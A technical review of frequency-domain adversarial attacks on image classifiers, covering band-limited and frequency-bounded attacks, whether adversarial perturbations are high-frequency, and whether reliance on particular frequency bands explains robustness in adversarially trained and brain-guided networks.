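A grating is a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, like a wave. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the coarsest grating is a uniform shade, and the finest has 16 light and 16 dark stripes, each one pixel wide. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of gratings. For one colour channel of N × N pixels, it computes a coefficient for every pair of frequencies u and v:

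X(u, v) = (1/N) · Σ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um + vn)/N)

The sum runs over all pixel positions m and n. Each coefficient is a complex number that gives the strength of one grating and the position of its stripes. A picture of a single grating has at most two nonzero coefficients, and both describe the same stripes. In a photograph of a dog, nearly all the coefficients are nonzero. The low-frequency coefficients carry the dog's outline and shading, and they are usually much larger than the high-frequency ones, which carry its fur and sharp edges.

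The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does the same job with real numbers only. For a row of N pixels it is

g(k) = λ(k) · Σ x(n) · cos( (2n + 1)kπ / 2N )

where λ(0) = √(1/N) and every other λ(k) = √(2/N). A row that darkens steadily, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, has the coefficients 1.00, 0.45, 0 and 0.03, so almost all of it is coarse. A row that alternates, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, has the coefficients 1.00, 0.23, 0 and 0.55. For a whole picture, a program transforms the rows and then the columns.

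The squares of the pixel values in the first row add up to 1.20, and so do the squares of its coefficients. With the scaling above, both transforms are orthonormal, so they preserve L2 length. Like a rotation, they change only the axes that describe the image.

### Inside or outside the bound

Suppose a developer reports 60% accuracy against all changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5, and a tester then attacks the model under the same limit using only low frequencies. An unrestricted attacker could make any change the tester can, so a perfect unrestricted attack would do at least as well. If accuracy falls to 40%, the developer's figure was too high because the original attack missed adversarial examples within its own bound. The restriction made the search easier but did not expose the model to a new kind of threat. If accuracy is 70%, the tester learns something about where the model's weaknesses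 lie, but nothing about threats beyond the original claim.

A frequency attack tests something new only if it has a larger budget or limits the perturbation in a different space. For example, a limit on the change to each frequency coefficient allows some perturbations that a limit on the change to each pixel forbids.

L∞ bounds need more care, because a rotation does not preserve the largest change to a pixel. Take a row of four changes, in brightness levels out of 255: 8, 8, −8, −8. If we remove its finest cosine pattern, the row becomes 9.7, 4, −4, −9.7. The L2 length drops from 16 to 14.8, but the largest change rises to 9.7, which exceeds a limit of 8. An attacker who keeps only the sign of each entry and multiplies it by 8 restores the original row, including the fine pattern they meant to exclude, which makes up about 15% of the row's squared length.

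*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) and *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) both note this leak into other frequencies in their own L∞ attacks. An attacker can avoid it by scaling down the whole change until it fits the L∞ limit, but that weakens the attack. Results for "low-frequency" L∞ attacks therefore often come from changes that contain some higher frequencies.

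### Adding one grating at a time

The simplest frequency test uses a single grating and doesn't optimise the image. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to try this. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over every part of the picture. Such a filter turns a grating into another grating of the same frequency, changing only its strength and position. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour removes a uniform shade but doubles the strength of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel.

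Tsuzuku and Sato prove that if a network consists only of such filters, and the filters wrap around at the picture's edges, the changes that disturb its output most are single gratings. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so the proof only suggests where to look. The test itself, now usually called a Fourier heat map, works as follows:

1. Choose a frequency and make a grating of fixed size.
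2. Add it to a batch of test images.
3. Record how often the network makes an error, or how often its answer changes.
4. Plot the result as one coloured square, and repeat for every other frequency.

An attacker can then add a single grating at the most damaging frequency to every image. This requires only the network's predicted labels, not gradients or confidence scores. Tsuzuku and Sato found that a single grating with an L∞ size of 10/255 changed the predictions of various ordinary networks on around 40% of images, and one of 20/255 on around 70%. Both sizes exceed the usual limits, and PGD would have fooled these undefended networks with much smaller changes. The result does show, however, that one fixed pattern, found by trying a short list of frequencies, works on many images.

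Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used heat maps to compare training methods. They perturbed each colour channel separately and gave each grating an L2 length of 4 on CIFAR-10, at least eight times the usual limit, and 15.7 on ImageNet, at least five times the usual limit. In a single channel, gratings of these lengths brighten and darken the picture by about 45/255 on CIFAR-10 and 25/255 on ImageNet.

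On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with random noise both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues confirmed this with random noise of length 8, filtered to a chosen band. When the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other two networks.

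These results show that adversarial training can make a model worse at handling some large, smooth changes. The changes lie far outside the usual bound, so no test within the bound could reveal this weakness, and the results don't contradict any score at 8/255. Heat maps measure average sensitivity to one pattern at a time, with a random sign. An attacker who combines many gratings and adjusts them to each picture can do far more damage, so a frequency that looks safe on a heat map may still be vulnerable.

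Simple gratings can still greatly reduce accuracy if they are strong enough. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues found gratings of length 24 that cut accuracy to below 10% while leaving the object recognisable.

### Restricting PGD to a band

A band-limited attack searches for the most damaging combination of the permitted patterns. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, built one from a version of PGD with momentum, which averages each gradient with earlier ones. At each step, the attack

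1. computes the DCT of the current change δ,
2. sets every coefficient outside the chosen band to zero, a step called masking,
3. transforms the result back into pixels and adds it to the image, and
4. uses the gradient of the loss at that image to update δ.

Sharma and colleagues resized ImageNet pictures to 299 × 299 pixels and, in their main comparison, restricted the attack to the lowest 128 × 128 frequencies, about 18% of the total. They attacked the four best defences from a 2017 competition, whose L∞ limit was 16/255. All four defences cleaned the image before passing it to a group of networks. To compare the cleaning steps fairly, the researchers put each one in front of the same adversarially trained network.

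The table shows the share of images on which one-step attacks fooled each target network. Sharma and colleagues prepared the attacks on three other adversarially trained networks and then transferred them to the target.

| Target | Unrestricted attack | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 22% | 30% |
| Adversarially trained network | 5.9% | 30% |
| The same, with a trained noise remover (competition winner) | 3.9% | 29% |
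| The same, with random resizing and padding | 4.5% | 28% |
| The same, with shifts, zooms and rotations | 6.9% | 30% |
| The same, with smoothing | 17% | 29% |

The defences appeared several times more robust than the undefended network under the unrestricted attack, but this difference disappeared under the low-frequency attack. Masks that kept the same number of high, middle or random frequencies were always less effective, so the attack's success depended on which frequencies the mask kept, not only on how many.

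Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences relied on adversarial changes being high-frequency. But the low-frequency attack had the same 16/255 limit as the unrestricted one, so its success shows that the defences were not robust even within their own bound. When the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network and took ten steps instead of one, the unrestricted attack succeeded consistently and the mask did not improve it. The table's middle column mostly reflects how weak one-step, transferred attacks are.

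The low-frequency changes were also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues describe the unrestricted changes at 16/255 as imperceptible, but low-frequency changes of the same size appeared as blotches. A standing woman was still recognizable in the altered image, so the label remained correct. A change of a given L∞ size can therefore be invisible or obvious, depending on its frequency.

Maiya and colleagues used a limit of 4/255 and report instead that low-frequency changes are imperceptible on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset drawn from it. Both groups judged visibility from example images, and the fourfold difference in their limits could easily explain the disagreement. Maiya and colleagues also found that adversarial training on these datasets improved robustness at every frequency, including the low ones. The equal vulnerability in the table therefore applies to defences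 from 2017 at a large ε, not to adversarial training in general.

On CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues found that masking frequencies only weakened the attack. Against an adversarially trained network, with perturbations limited to 8/255 as in its training, the attack's success rate was 54.6% with all 32 × 32 frequencies, 46.4% with the lowest 16 × 16 and 26.5% with the lowest 4 × 4. We should expect this decline when an attack searches smaller and smaller parts of the same set of perturbations and the unrestricted search was already fairly good.

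F-PGD, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the DCT with the Fourier transform and can select any ring of frequencies. They tested it on an ordinary ImageNet network with about 73% clean accuracy. In the table, frequency is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture.

| Frequencies open to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 50.6% |
| 0 to 15 | 17.5% |
| 15 to 30 | 4.8% |
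| 45 to 60 | 5.1% |
| 75 to 90 | 3.0% |
| 105 to 120 | 6.8% |
| 145 to 159 | 58.3% |

An attack restricted to almost any frequency band can make the network misclassify images. Attacks in the lowest and highest bands seem less effective partly because those bands contain few frequencies. In a 224 × 224 image, the band from 0 to 15 contains about 700 of the 50,176 frequencies, while the band from 75 to 90 contains about 7,800. Comparing the bands therefore doesn't show that a low-frequency pattern is less harmful than a high-frequency one of the same size.

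Zhang and colleagues also offer a variant, F-PGD-L, that stays strictly within its frequency band. It omits the sign and clipping steps and fixes only the average size of the change at each step. If the average is 2 brightness levels, three pixels might stay the same while a fourth changes by 8. Limiting the average change to ε is looser than an L∞ limit of ε, which caps the change to every pixel, so F-PGD-L can make changes that F-PGD cannot. If F-PGD-L breaks a model that F-PGD did not, the F-PGD test may still have been sound.

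Band-limited attacks can also be used for training. Maiya and colleagues trained 64 models per dataset, each against attacks at a single frequency, and tested every model at every frequency. Each model was robust at its training frequency. Models trained on middle or high frequencies were also robust to a fairly broad range of others, while those trained on low frequencies were robust to fewer. As with fog and warping, robustness transferred only partly, even though all of these attacks had the same L∞ limit.

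### Limits set in frequency space

The JPEG attack in ImageNet-UA, the suite of unforeseen attacks, applies its limit to DCT coefficients instead of pixel values. A JPEG file divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the 64 DCT coefficients of each block, rounded to save space. Kang and colleagues run PGD on these coefficients, changing each by at most ε, then round them and convert them back into pixels. Rounding normally blocks the gradient, so the attack uses a smooth approximation of rounding.

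An L∞ limit on 64 pixels defines a cube in 64 dimensions. If we ignore rounding and colour conversion, the same limit on 64 coefficients defines a cube of the same size, but rotated, so each cube has corners that lie outside the other. If every coefficient changes by one unit, the changes can add up to about seven units at a single pixel. If every pixel in a block becomes one unit brighter, the coefficient for average brightness changes by eight units. Training a classifier against attacks within one cube may therefore not protect it against attacks in the corners of the other.

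An L2 ball keeps its shape under any rotation, which may be why L2 training does much better against the JPEG attack than L∞ training. Models without adversarial training do very badly. In the earlier version of ImageNet-UA, where a score of 100 means as robust as a model trained against the attack, Kang and colleagues report JPEG scores between 1.8 and 1.9 for eight such models. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, raised a network's score against snow from 11.9 to 24.7 but left its JPEG score at 1.8.

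Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, limited the size of each Fourier coefficient and attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. With a limit of 20/255 per coefficient, the attack reduced their accuracy to almost zero. Under an orthonormal transform, this limit allows an L2 norm of up to √3,072 × 20/255, or about 4.3, while the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 allows at most 1.74. The attack therefore had both a larger L2 budget and a differently shaped set of allowed changes. Its success shows how quickly the models' robustness falls outside the set of changes they were trained on, but it doesn't refute their leaderboard scores.

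Limits on frequency coefficients can also match human vision more closely than a pixel norm does. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) limits each DCT coefficient in an 8 × 8 block according to the smallest change people can detect at that frequency, so the attacker can make larger changes where the eye is less sensitive. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) also changes DCT coefficients directly, with no pixel limit. Such attacks test a different claim from robustness within a pixel-norm bound, so a tester has to show separately that the altered images keep their labels.

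### Are adversarial changes mostly high-frequency?

Many researchers once assumed that adversarial changes are high-frequency noise, because the changes are hard to see and because blurring and JPEG compression, which both remove fine detail, seemed at first to be good defences. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) appears to support this view, reporting that several attacks on 200 CIFAR-10 images changed mostly middle and high frequencies.

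However, that comparison divides the change in each coefficient by the coefficient's original value. If an attack adds 0.1 to a low-frequency coefficient of 10 and 0.1 to a high-frequency coefficient of 0.1, the measured changes are 1% and 100%. Since most pictures have small high-frequency coefficients, even a change spread evenly over all frequencies would look high-frequency. Yin and colleagues found that when PGD attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its changes to the images were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies. When it attacked an adversarially trained network, the changes were concentrated at low frequencies, much like the pictures themselves.

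Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequencies at which an adversarial change most affects a network's output depend on the dataset. In their measurements, high frequencies had the most effect on normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, and adversarial training shifted this sensitivity toward lower frequencies. For TinyImageNet and ImageNet, low to middle frequencies had the most effect even before adversarial training. The pattern held for a second network architecture and for L2 attacks.

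The result also held when the researchers shrank the ImageNet images. This counts against a simpler explanation suggested by Sharma and colleagues, that CIFAR-10 behaves differently because its images are too small to contain a wide range of frequencies. If size were the cause, the shrunken ImageNet images should have behaved like CIFAR-10.

An experiment in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) gives more direct evidence because it changes the data but keeps the method the same. The researchers flipped the frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, swapping coarse and fine content. During adversarial training, the attack's changes were largely low-frequency on the original dataset, but on the flipped dataset they stayed at high frequencies throughout. Attacks thus seem to concentrate on the frequencies that carry useful information about the class.

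*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that an attacker with full access to a model adapts the perturbation to the frequencies at which the model is most sensitive. A defence that blocks one band may therefore only shift the attack to another. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024), the most effective attack on ordinary networks combined low-frequency bands with the finer parts of those bands. It succeeded 99% of the time on average and outperformed attacks confined to a single band.

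### Recent attacks and defences

Input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation (IFAP), an attack by Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda (*IEEE Access*, December 2025), fits its frequencies to each picture instead of using a fixed band. It computes a change from the model's gradients, then reshapes that change in the DCT domain until its spectrum follows the picture's (Doshisha University, *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems*, 2026). A smooth sky would receive mostly smooth changes, and a woven fabric finer ones.

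Yoshida and Okuda measure how well a change's frequency profile matches the picture's with a score called Frequency Cosine Similarity. An ordinary cosine similarity compares the shapes of two profiles and ignores their sizes. If a picture has strengths of 4, 2 and 1 in three bands, a change with strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 scores a perfect 1, while a change with equal strength in every band scores 0.88. The university reports that IFAP's changes fooled a wide range of networks, and that they resembled the original pictures more closely and survived JPEG compression and blurring better than those of earlier attacks.

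The new score favours IFAP because it measures the property the attack was designed to have. The other evidence that the changes look natural also comes from automatic measures, which Fazlija and colleagues found to be a poor substitute for human judgement. IFAP's resistance to blurring and compression is more informative, because it bears directly on defences that clean images. Matching the picture's spectrum does not by itself create a new threat, because if the change also stays within the usual pixel limit, IFAP searches part of a set that AutoAttack already covers.

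Some recent defences still depend on which frequencies adversarial changes occupy. *MANI-Pure* (2025) cleans an image by adding noise and then removing it with an image generator. The paper observes that common attacks concentrate their changes at high frequencies, so its method adapts the noise to target the most affected frequencies. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also uses the frequencies that attacks damage to guide the cleaning. *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* describes adversarial changes as high-frequency and trains networks to have smoother gradients.

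These methods may work well against the attacks they were designed to stop, but an attacker who knows about the defence can switch to frequencies that it leaves unchanged. For example, the noise remover that won the 2017 competition offered no protection against low-frequency changes. A low-frequency attack at the standard ε would be an easy first adaptive test for any such defence. If the attack broke the defence, that would show that the original score was too high.

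There is less reason to repeat that test on adversarially trained models. AutoAttack already comes within about 2% of the best-known L∞ results on these models, so a band-limited attack at the same ε is unlikely to lower their scores much. Attacks outside the bound could still reveal new weaknesses, but the main results predate today's leading models. Sharma and colleagues tested defences from 2017, and Faghri and colleagues tested RobustBench models three years before MeanSparse set the current records. Results for the JPEG attack are more recent because the later version of ImageNet-UA includes models from 2023.

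## Does reliance on certain frequencies explain robustness?

A model's frequency profile describes how much it depends on coarse, medium and fine detail. Attacks tend to concentrate on the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive, and robust models often have different profiles from fragile ones. But in recent experiments, models acquired the profile of a robust model without becoming robust. This is evidence against judging a new model's robustness by its profile, and against changing a model's profile to make it more robust.

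### The low-frequency hypothesis

The most common version of this idea is that robust models rely on low frequencies. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues tested it in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023), using networks trained to resemble animal vision. One network learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and also to treat two images as similar if they produced similar activity in mouse V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A second network, trained on TinyImageNet, learned to predict the responses of monkey V1. Both became more robust. On average, the smallest L∞ change that could make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class rose from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255 with the mouse data, and from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255 with the monkey data.

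Li and colleagues then calculated the half-power frequency of these adversarial changes, the frequency below which half of a change's power (its squared strength) lies. It was about 10 cycles across the picture for the mouse-guided network, compared with 14 for an ordinary network. For the monkey-guided network, it was only about 3% lower than for an ordinary one.

Their other measure uses hybrid images instead of an attack. Each hybrid combines the low frequencies of one picture, such as a cat, with the high frequencies of another, such as a truck. As the cutoff frequency between them rises, the image contains more of the cat, and at some point the network's classification changes from truck to cat. This happened at 37% of the maximum frequency for the mouse-guided network and 53% for the ordinary one, so the mouse-guided network needed less of the cat's detail. The monkey-guided network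 switched at 38%, compared with 43% for its ordinary counterpart.

The pattern also held for CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Every robust model had a lower half-power frequency than the ordinary models, and models with lower values tended to withstand larger changes.

Li and colleagues imposed the bias directly by putting a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network, which made it more robust to both attacks and common corruptions. Their blur halves the strength of a pattern with four cycles across a CIFAR-10 picture and reduces one with eight cycles to about 6% of its original strength. An attacker who uses fine patterns must therefore make them much stronger to have the same effect on the network. The blur works partly by weakening the attack before it reaches the network, so the result is only indirect evidence about what makes other models robust. Stronger blurs eventually lowered accuracy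 on corrupted images.

Li and colleagues claim only that low frequencies are part of the explanation. They suspect that monkey V1 also supplies robust features of higher frequency. They estimate that mouse V1 neurons prefer patterns of about 2.7 cycles per picture and monkey V1 neurons about 16.3, based on another group's measurements of V1 neurons and the size of the pictures shown to the animals.

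Profiles that don't depend on attacks give the hypothesis some further support. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks*, looked for the smallest set of frequencies that a trained network needs. They multiplied each image's Fourier coefficients by a mask M and adjusted the mask to minimise

sum over images of [ L(masked image) − L(original image) ]² + λ · ‖M‖₁

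The first term keeps the network's loss the same, and the second removes every frequency the network does not need. On five ImageNet classes, an adversarially trained network's mask kept more low frequencies than an ordinary network's, though the shift was stronger in some image directions than in others. Training on rotated images instead shifted the mask towards high frequencies.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports a larger comparison of 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. It measured how much of its accuracy each network kept on images without high frequencies. Networks that kept more tended to be more robust to a weak PGD attack at 0.5/255. Among adversarially trained networks, however, robustness rose with this measure only up to a point and then fell. A low-frequency profile therefore cannot serve as a robustness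 score, because a developer who kept pushing a model towards low frequencies would eventually make it less robust while the measure continued to rise.

### Critical-band masking and the human channel

People are robust to most of the changes that fool networks, but they don't seem to rely on the lowest frequencies. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, compared people with networks using critical-band masking, a technique from hearing research:

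1. They turned ImageNet pictures grey and reduced their contrast to 20%.
2. They added random noise from a single octave of frequencies. An octave is a doubling, such as 28 to 56 cycles across the picture.
3. They asked people and networks to choose one of 16 categories, and found how strong the noise had to be to reduce accuracy to 50%.
4. They repeated this for seven octaves and fitted a bell curve to the results.

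If faint noise in one octave of spatial frequency stops someone recognising objects, that person must depend on that octave. The curve fitted to this sensitivity across frequencies is called a channel, and it has a width, a centre and a peak sensitivity.

The 14 participants' channel was one octave wide and centred at about 40 cycles per picture. People use a similarly narrow channel to read letters. The exact width is uncertain, because 1.00 octave comes from a curve fitted to the participants' average results, while curves fitted to each person separately had an average width of 1.43 octaves. All 76 networks had wider channels than the participants, mostly two to four times the human width. Noise too coarse or too fine to trouble people therefore still caused the networks to make mistakes.

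This suggests that narrowing a network's channel might make the network more robust, and Subramanian and colleagues recommend trying it. Yet adversarial training made networks more robust while widening their channels further. Among adversarially trained networks, the channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 66% of the variance in robustness, and networks with wider channels tended to be more robust. If a narrow channel protects people, adversarial training must protect networks in some other way.

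The 66% is weak evidence that the channel matters. It comes from a three-variable fit to at most ten networks, which is very few. The attack also had an L∞ limit of 0.1, more than six times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test at 4/255, they found no significant correlation between channel width and robustness among these networks. They think the attack at that limit was too weak to reveal differences between the networks.

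The 50% threshold may cause part of the widening. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast pictures even without noise. Suppose one network starts at 85% accuracy and another at 55%, and noise in a certain octave lowers each network's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Only the second falls below 50%, so only its channel appears to include that octave. The three most strongly trained networks started below 50%, and the study's supplement lists them among the networks the method could not test.

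Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this by dividing each network's accuracy by its accuracy without noise. They also used many more images and all 1,000 classes. They report that the correlation then reversed, so that narrower channels went with higher adversarial robustness, although their summary of the finding states the opposite. Subramanian and colleagues tried a similar correction on some of their networks and found that the channels hardly changed. Because the sign of the correlation is in doubt, channel width is a poor indicator of a model's robustness.

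### Guiding networks with brain recordings

A test of cause and effect needs models whose robustness comes with a known change in frequency profile. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, produced such models through neural guidance, which trains a network to match human brain activity while it learns to classify images. They used brain scans of a person looking at nearly 10,000 photographs. Training a classifier takes many more images than that, so they first trained a separate network to predict how a given brain region would respond to any picture. The classifier then learned to minimise

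classification loss + α · ‖its guess at the brain response − the predicted brain response‖₂²

where α sets how much the brain response counts.

The researchers trained seven classifiers, each guided by a different region of the brain's object-recognition pathway. All seven were more robust than the unguided network, and regions further along the pathway generally gave larger gains. The most robust classifier was guided by region TO. The classifiers ranked in the same order under AutoAttack and several other attacks. TO also had the clearest recordings, which may explain some of its lead.

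Three controls were no more robust than the unguided network. One learned to match the output of an untrained predictor, and two learned to match predicted brain responses to the wrong pictures. The gain therefore depended on pairing each picture with the brain response predicted for it, not just on having a second task.

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the frequency profiles of these networks. They attacked each network with PGD at 4/255, kept the changes that fooled it, and calculated what share of those changes' power lay in each frequency band. For each band, they then compared the difference in share from the unguided network with the gain in robustness. The table lists the bands where the two had a significant rank correlation.

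| Cycles across the picture | Correlation with gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The comparison covers the seven guided networks and the three controls. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.98 means that the two rankings differ about as much as if two pairs of neighbours had swapped places. On this evidence alone, the human channel seems to explain the networks' robustness very well. It could also explain Li and colleagues' results, because their blur leaves part of the human channel intact.

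### Training networks towards chosen frequencies

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by training new networks to rely on chosen frequencies, without any brain data. They altered some of the training images by phase scrambling. A grating's phase is the position of its stripes. Shapes and edges appear where the stripes of many gratings line up. Giving the gratings random phases destroys the shapes but leaves the amount of detail at each frequency unchanged. For every grating, the new phase is

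φ′ = angle of ( M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφᵣ) )

where φ is the original phase, φᵣ is a random one, and M is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the frequency. If M is 1, the grating stays where it was, and if M is 0, its position is random. With M at 0.5, an original phase of 0° and a random phase of 90° give a new phase of 45°. To favour the human channel, the researchers set M close to 1 inside it and close to 0 elsewhere. The only reliable clues to the label of a scrambled image were then in that band.

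They scrambled 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one. They trained five copies of every network on 50 ImageNet classes and tested them with PGD attacks on unaltered images, at seven limits from 1/255 to 7/255. The table compares the results with those of networks trained on normal images.

| Frequencies left intact in the altered images | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with the strong bias |
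| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Those that survive a blur (two versions) | Similar or slightly higher |
| Either the human channel or below 3.5 cycles, chosen at random for each image | Lower |
| All except the human channel | Lower |
| All except below 3.5 cycles | Lower by a larger amount |

The training changed the networks' profiles as intended. Networks trained towards the human channel relied on it more and became less robust. General damage from the scrambling is unlikely to explain this, because scrambling all frequencies except those below 3.5 cycles also alters most of the picture but did not lower robustness. Training towards both bands produced a profile much like those of the brain-guided networks, but robustness still fell.

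The low-frequency bias helped a little, but far less than it should have if it were the main cause of robustness. For a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues trained two more networks in much the same way as the brain-guided ones. One favoured frequencies below 3.5 cycles, and its profile shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as those of the brain-guided networks, but it was no more robust than any of the seven. The other used a mixture of blurs and shifted up to four times as far, but was only as robust as the network guided by brain region LO, whose profile had hardly shifted at low frequencies.

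The researchers also tried filtering out the unwanted frequencies, as most earlier studies had done, instead of scrambling them. Filtering shifted the profiles less precisely and didn't improve robustness.

These experiments have limits. Scrambling biases a whole network in one direction, whereas neurons in a single brain region prefer many different frequencies. Building the preference into the network's design might work better, and Li and colleagues improved robustness with a fixed blur layer. But Shao and colleagues point out that such a layer also changes the gradients an attacker uses, which makes the source of the gain hard to identify. None of the new networks were adversarially trained, so low frequencies might still matter more in networks that are.

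### Why the correlation was misleading

The ten networks behind the 0.98 correlation differed mainly in how they were guided. Any property that changes steadily from the early brain regions to the later ones would correlate with robustness across these networks, whether or not it affected robustness.

Calculating the profiles as shares that sum to 100% adds to the problem. Suppose an attack on one network puts 10 units of power into coarse patterns, 30 into medium ones and 60 into fine ones. If the attack on a second network differs only in putting 30 units into fine patterns, the medium share rises from 30% to 43%. The second network then seems to rely more on medium frequencies, although only its response to fine detail differs.

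A band also contains many features, some more useful than others. Shao and colleagues explain that scrambling teaches a network which band to use but not which features within it. They checked this by testing whether pairs of images that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in each network. Most of the frequency-biased networks were about as similar to the brain as normally trained networks were. They were much less similar than the brain-guided networks to V1 and to V4, an intermediate region.

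Shao and colleagues suggest that brain guidance works by changing how a network arranges images internally, so that different kinds of object become easier to separate. The network would then rely more on shapes and other stable features, and its frequency profile would change as a side effect. They report that copying only the coarse structure of the brain's arrangement reproduced the pattern of robustness gains. Salvatore and colleagues also explain robustness by the geometry of a network's categories, though they measure a different property, the number of dimensions.

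Other training based on human vision also suggests that reliance on low frequencies only partly explains robustness. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures that gradually became sharper, higher in contrast and more colourful, imitating human sight from birth to age 25. The networks became more resistant to attacks and relied more on shape. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary network's correct answers followed the shape 34% of the time. Imitating only the development of sharpness raised this to 41%, while a version with the development of contrast reached 73%. The researchers compared these versions on shape, not robustness, so the results don't show which part of the training helped against attacks.

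### What a frequency profile can diagnose

Shao and colleagues' profiles depend on norm-bounded tests, because both the profiles and the robustness scores come from PGD attacks within similar L∞ limits. The profiles looked much the same with other limits, an L2 bound and a single-step attack, so they don't depend on one setting. But all of these attacks follow the model's gradient within a norm bound. If a defence masks its gradients, the attack may search in the wrong places, and the profile will be as unreliable as the score. Hybrid images, Fourier masks and critical-band masking avoid this problem, but they measure how a model handles filtered or noisy pictures, not its robustness to an attacker.

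A frequency profile is more useful for deciding what to test next. In Gavrikov and Keuper's study, the networks with the highest adversarial robustness could recognise almost nothing from high frequencies alone, though some networks with the same limitation were much less robust. If a supposedly robust model can classify images from high frequencies alone, it is worth retesting with a stronger attack. A profile can also show which frequencies an attack should target. For example, the changes that fooled Li and colleagues' blurred network were mostly low-frequency.

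## How model gradients are compared with human judgements

A frequency profile does not show whether people would see anything meaningful in the patterns a model responds to, but researchers have two main ways to check. They can change an image along the model's gradient towards a chosen class and see whether it starts to resemble that class. They can also compare where an attack changes an image with the areas people find important for recognising the object. The results can disagree, because an attack may change those areas without adding anything recognisable.

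### Following the gradient towards a class

Suppose someone repeatedly changes a photograph of a dog in whatever direction most increases a network's score for "bird". With an ordinarily trained network, the picture becomes grainy and no bird appears, even though the network comes to classify it as a bird with high confidence.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed networks' input gradients as pictures, with no processing except scaling and clipping extreme values. An ordinary network's gradients looked like noise, while an adversarially trained network's gradients showed edges and other visible features of the object. The researchers then attacked both kinds of network using PGD, allowing much larger changes to the image than adversarial training had. Attacks on the ordinary networks produced noisy copies of the original image,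 but attacks on the adversarially trained networks often produced images that looked like another class. Researchers now say that such networks have perceptually aligned gradients.

The limit on the size of the change must be large, because people would barely notice a change of the size used in training. The resulting pictures show what a model associates with a class, but they don't measure how large a change it can withstand.

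Tsipras and colleagues also give a mathematical example that helps explain the noisy gradients. Suppose each image has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature averages 0.03 in the direction of the label and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features. If an attacker shifts each of them by 0.06 against the label, their average has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time.

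A robust classifier has to use the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. Its gradient is concentrated on that one feature, whereas the ordinary classifier's gradient is spread over 10,000 weak ones. If the weak features were pixels, the ordinary classifier's gradient would have no visible shape.

### The same effect under randomised smoothing

Aligned gradients might have been a side effect of training on attacked images. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of an image:

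f̂(x) = average of f(x + z), where each entry of z is random noise with standard deviation σ

Here f gives the probability of each class. A small attack has little effect on the average, because noisy copies of the attacked image resemble noisy copies of the original. The average also provides a certificate, an L2 distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same. A program can only estimate the average from a sample of noisy copies, so in practice the certificate holds with high probability. A larger σ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate.

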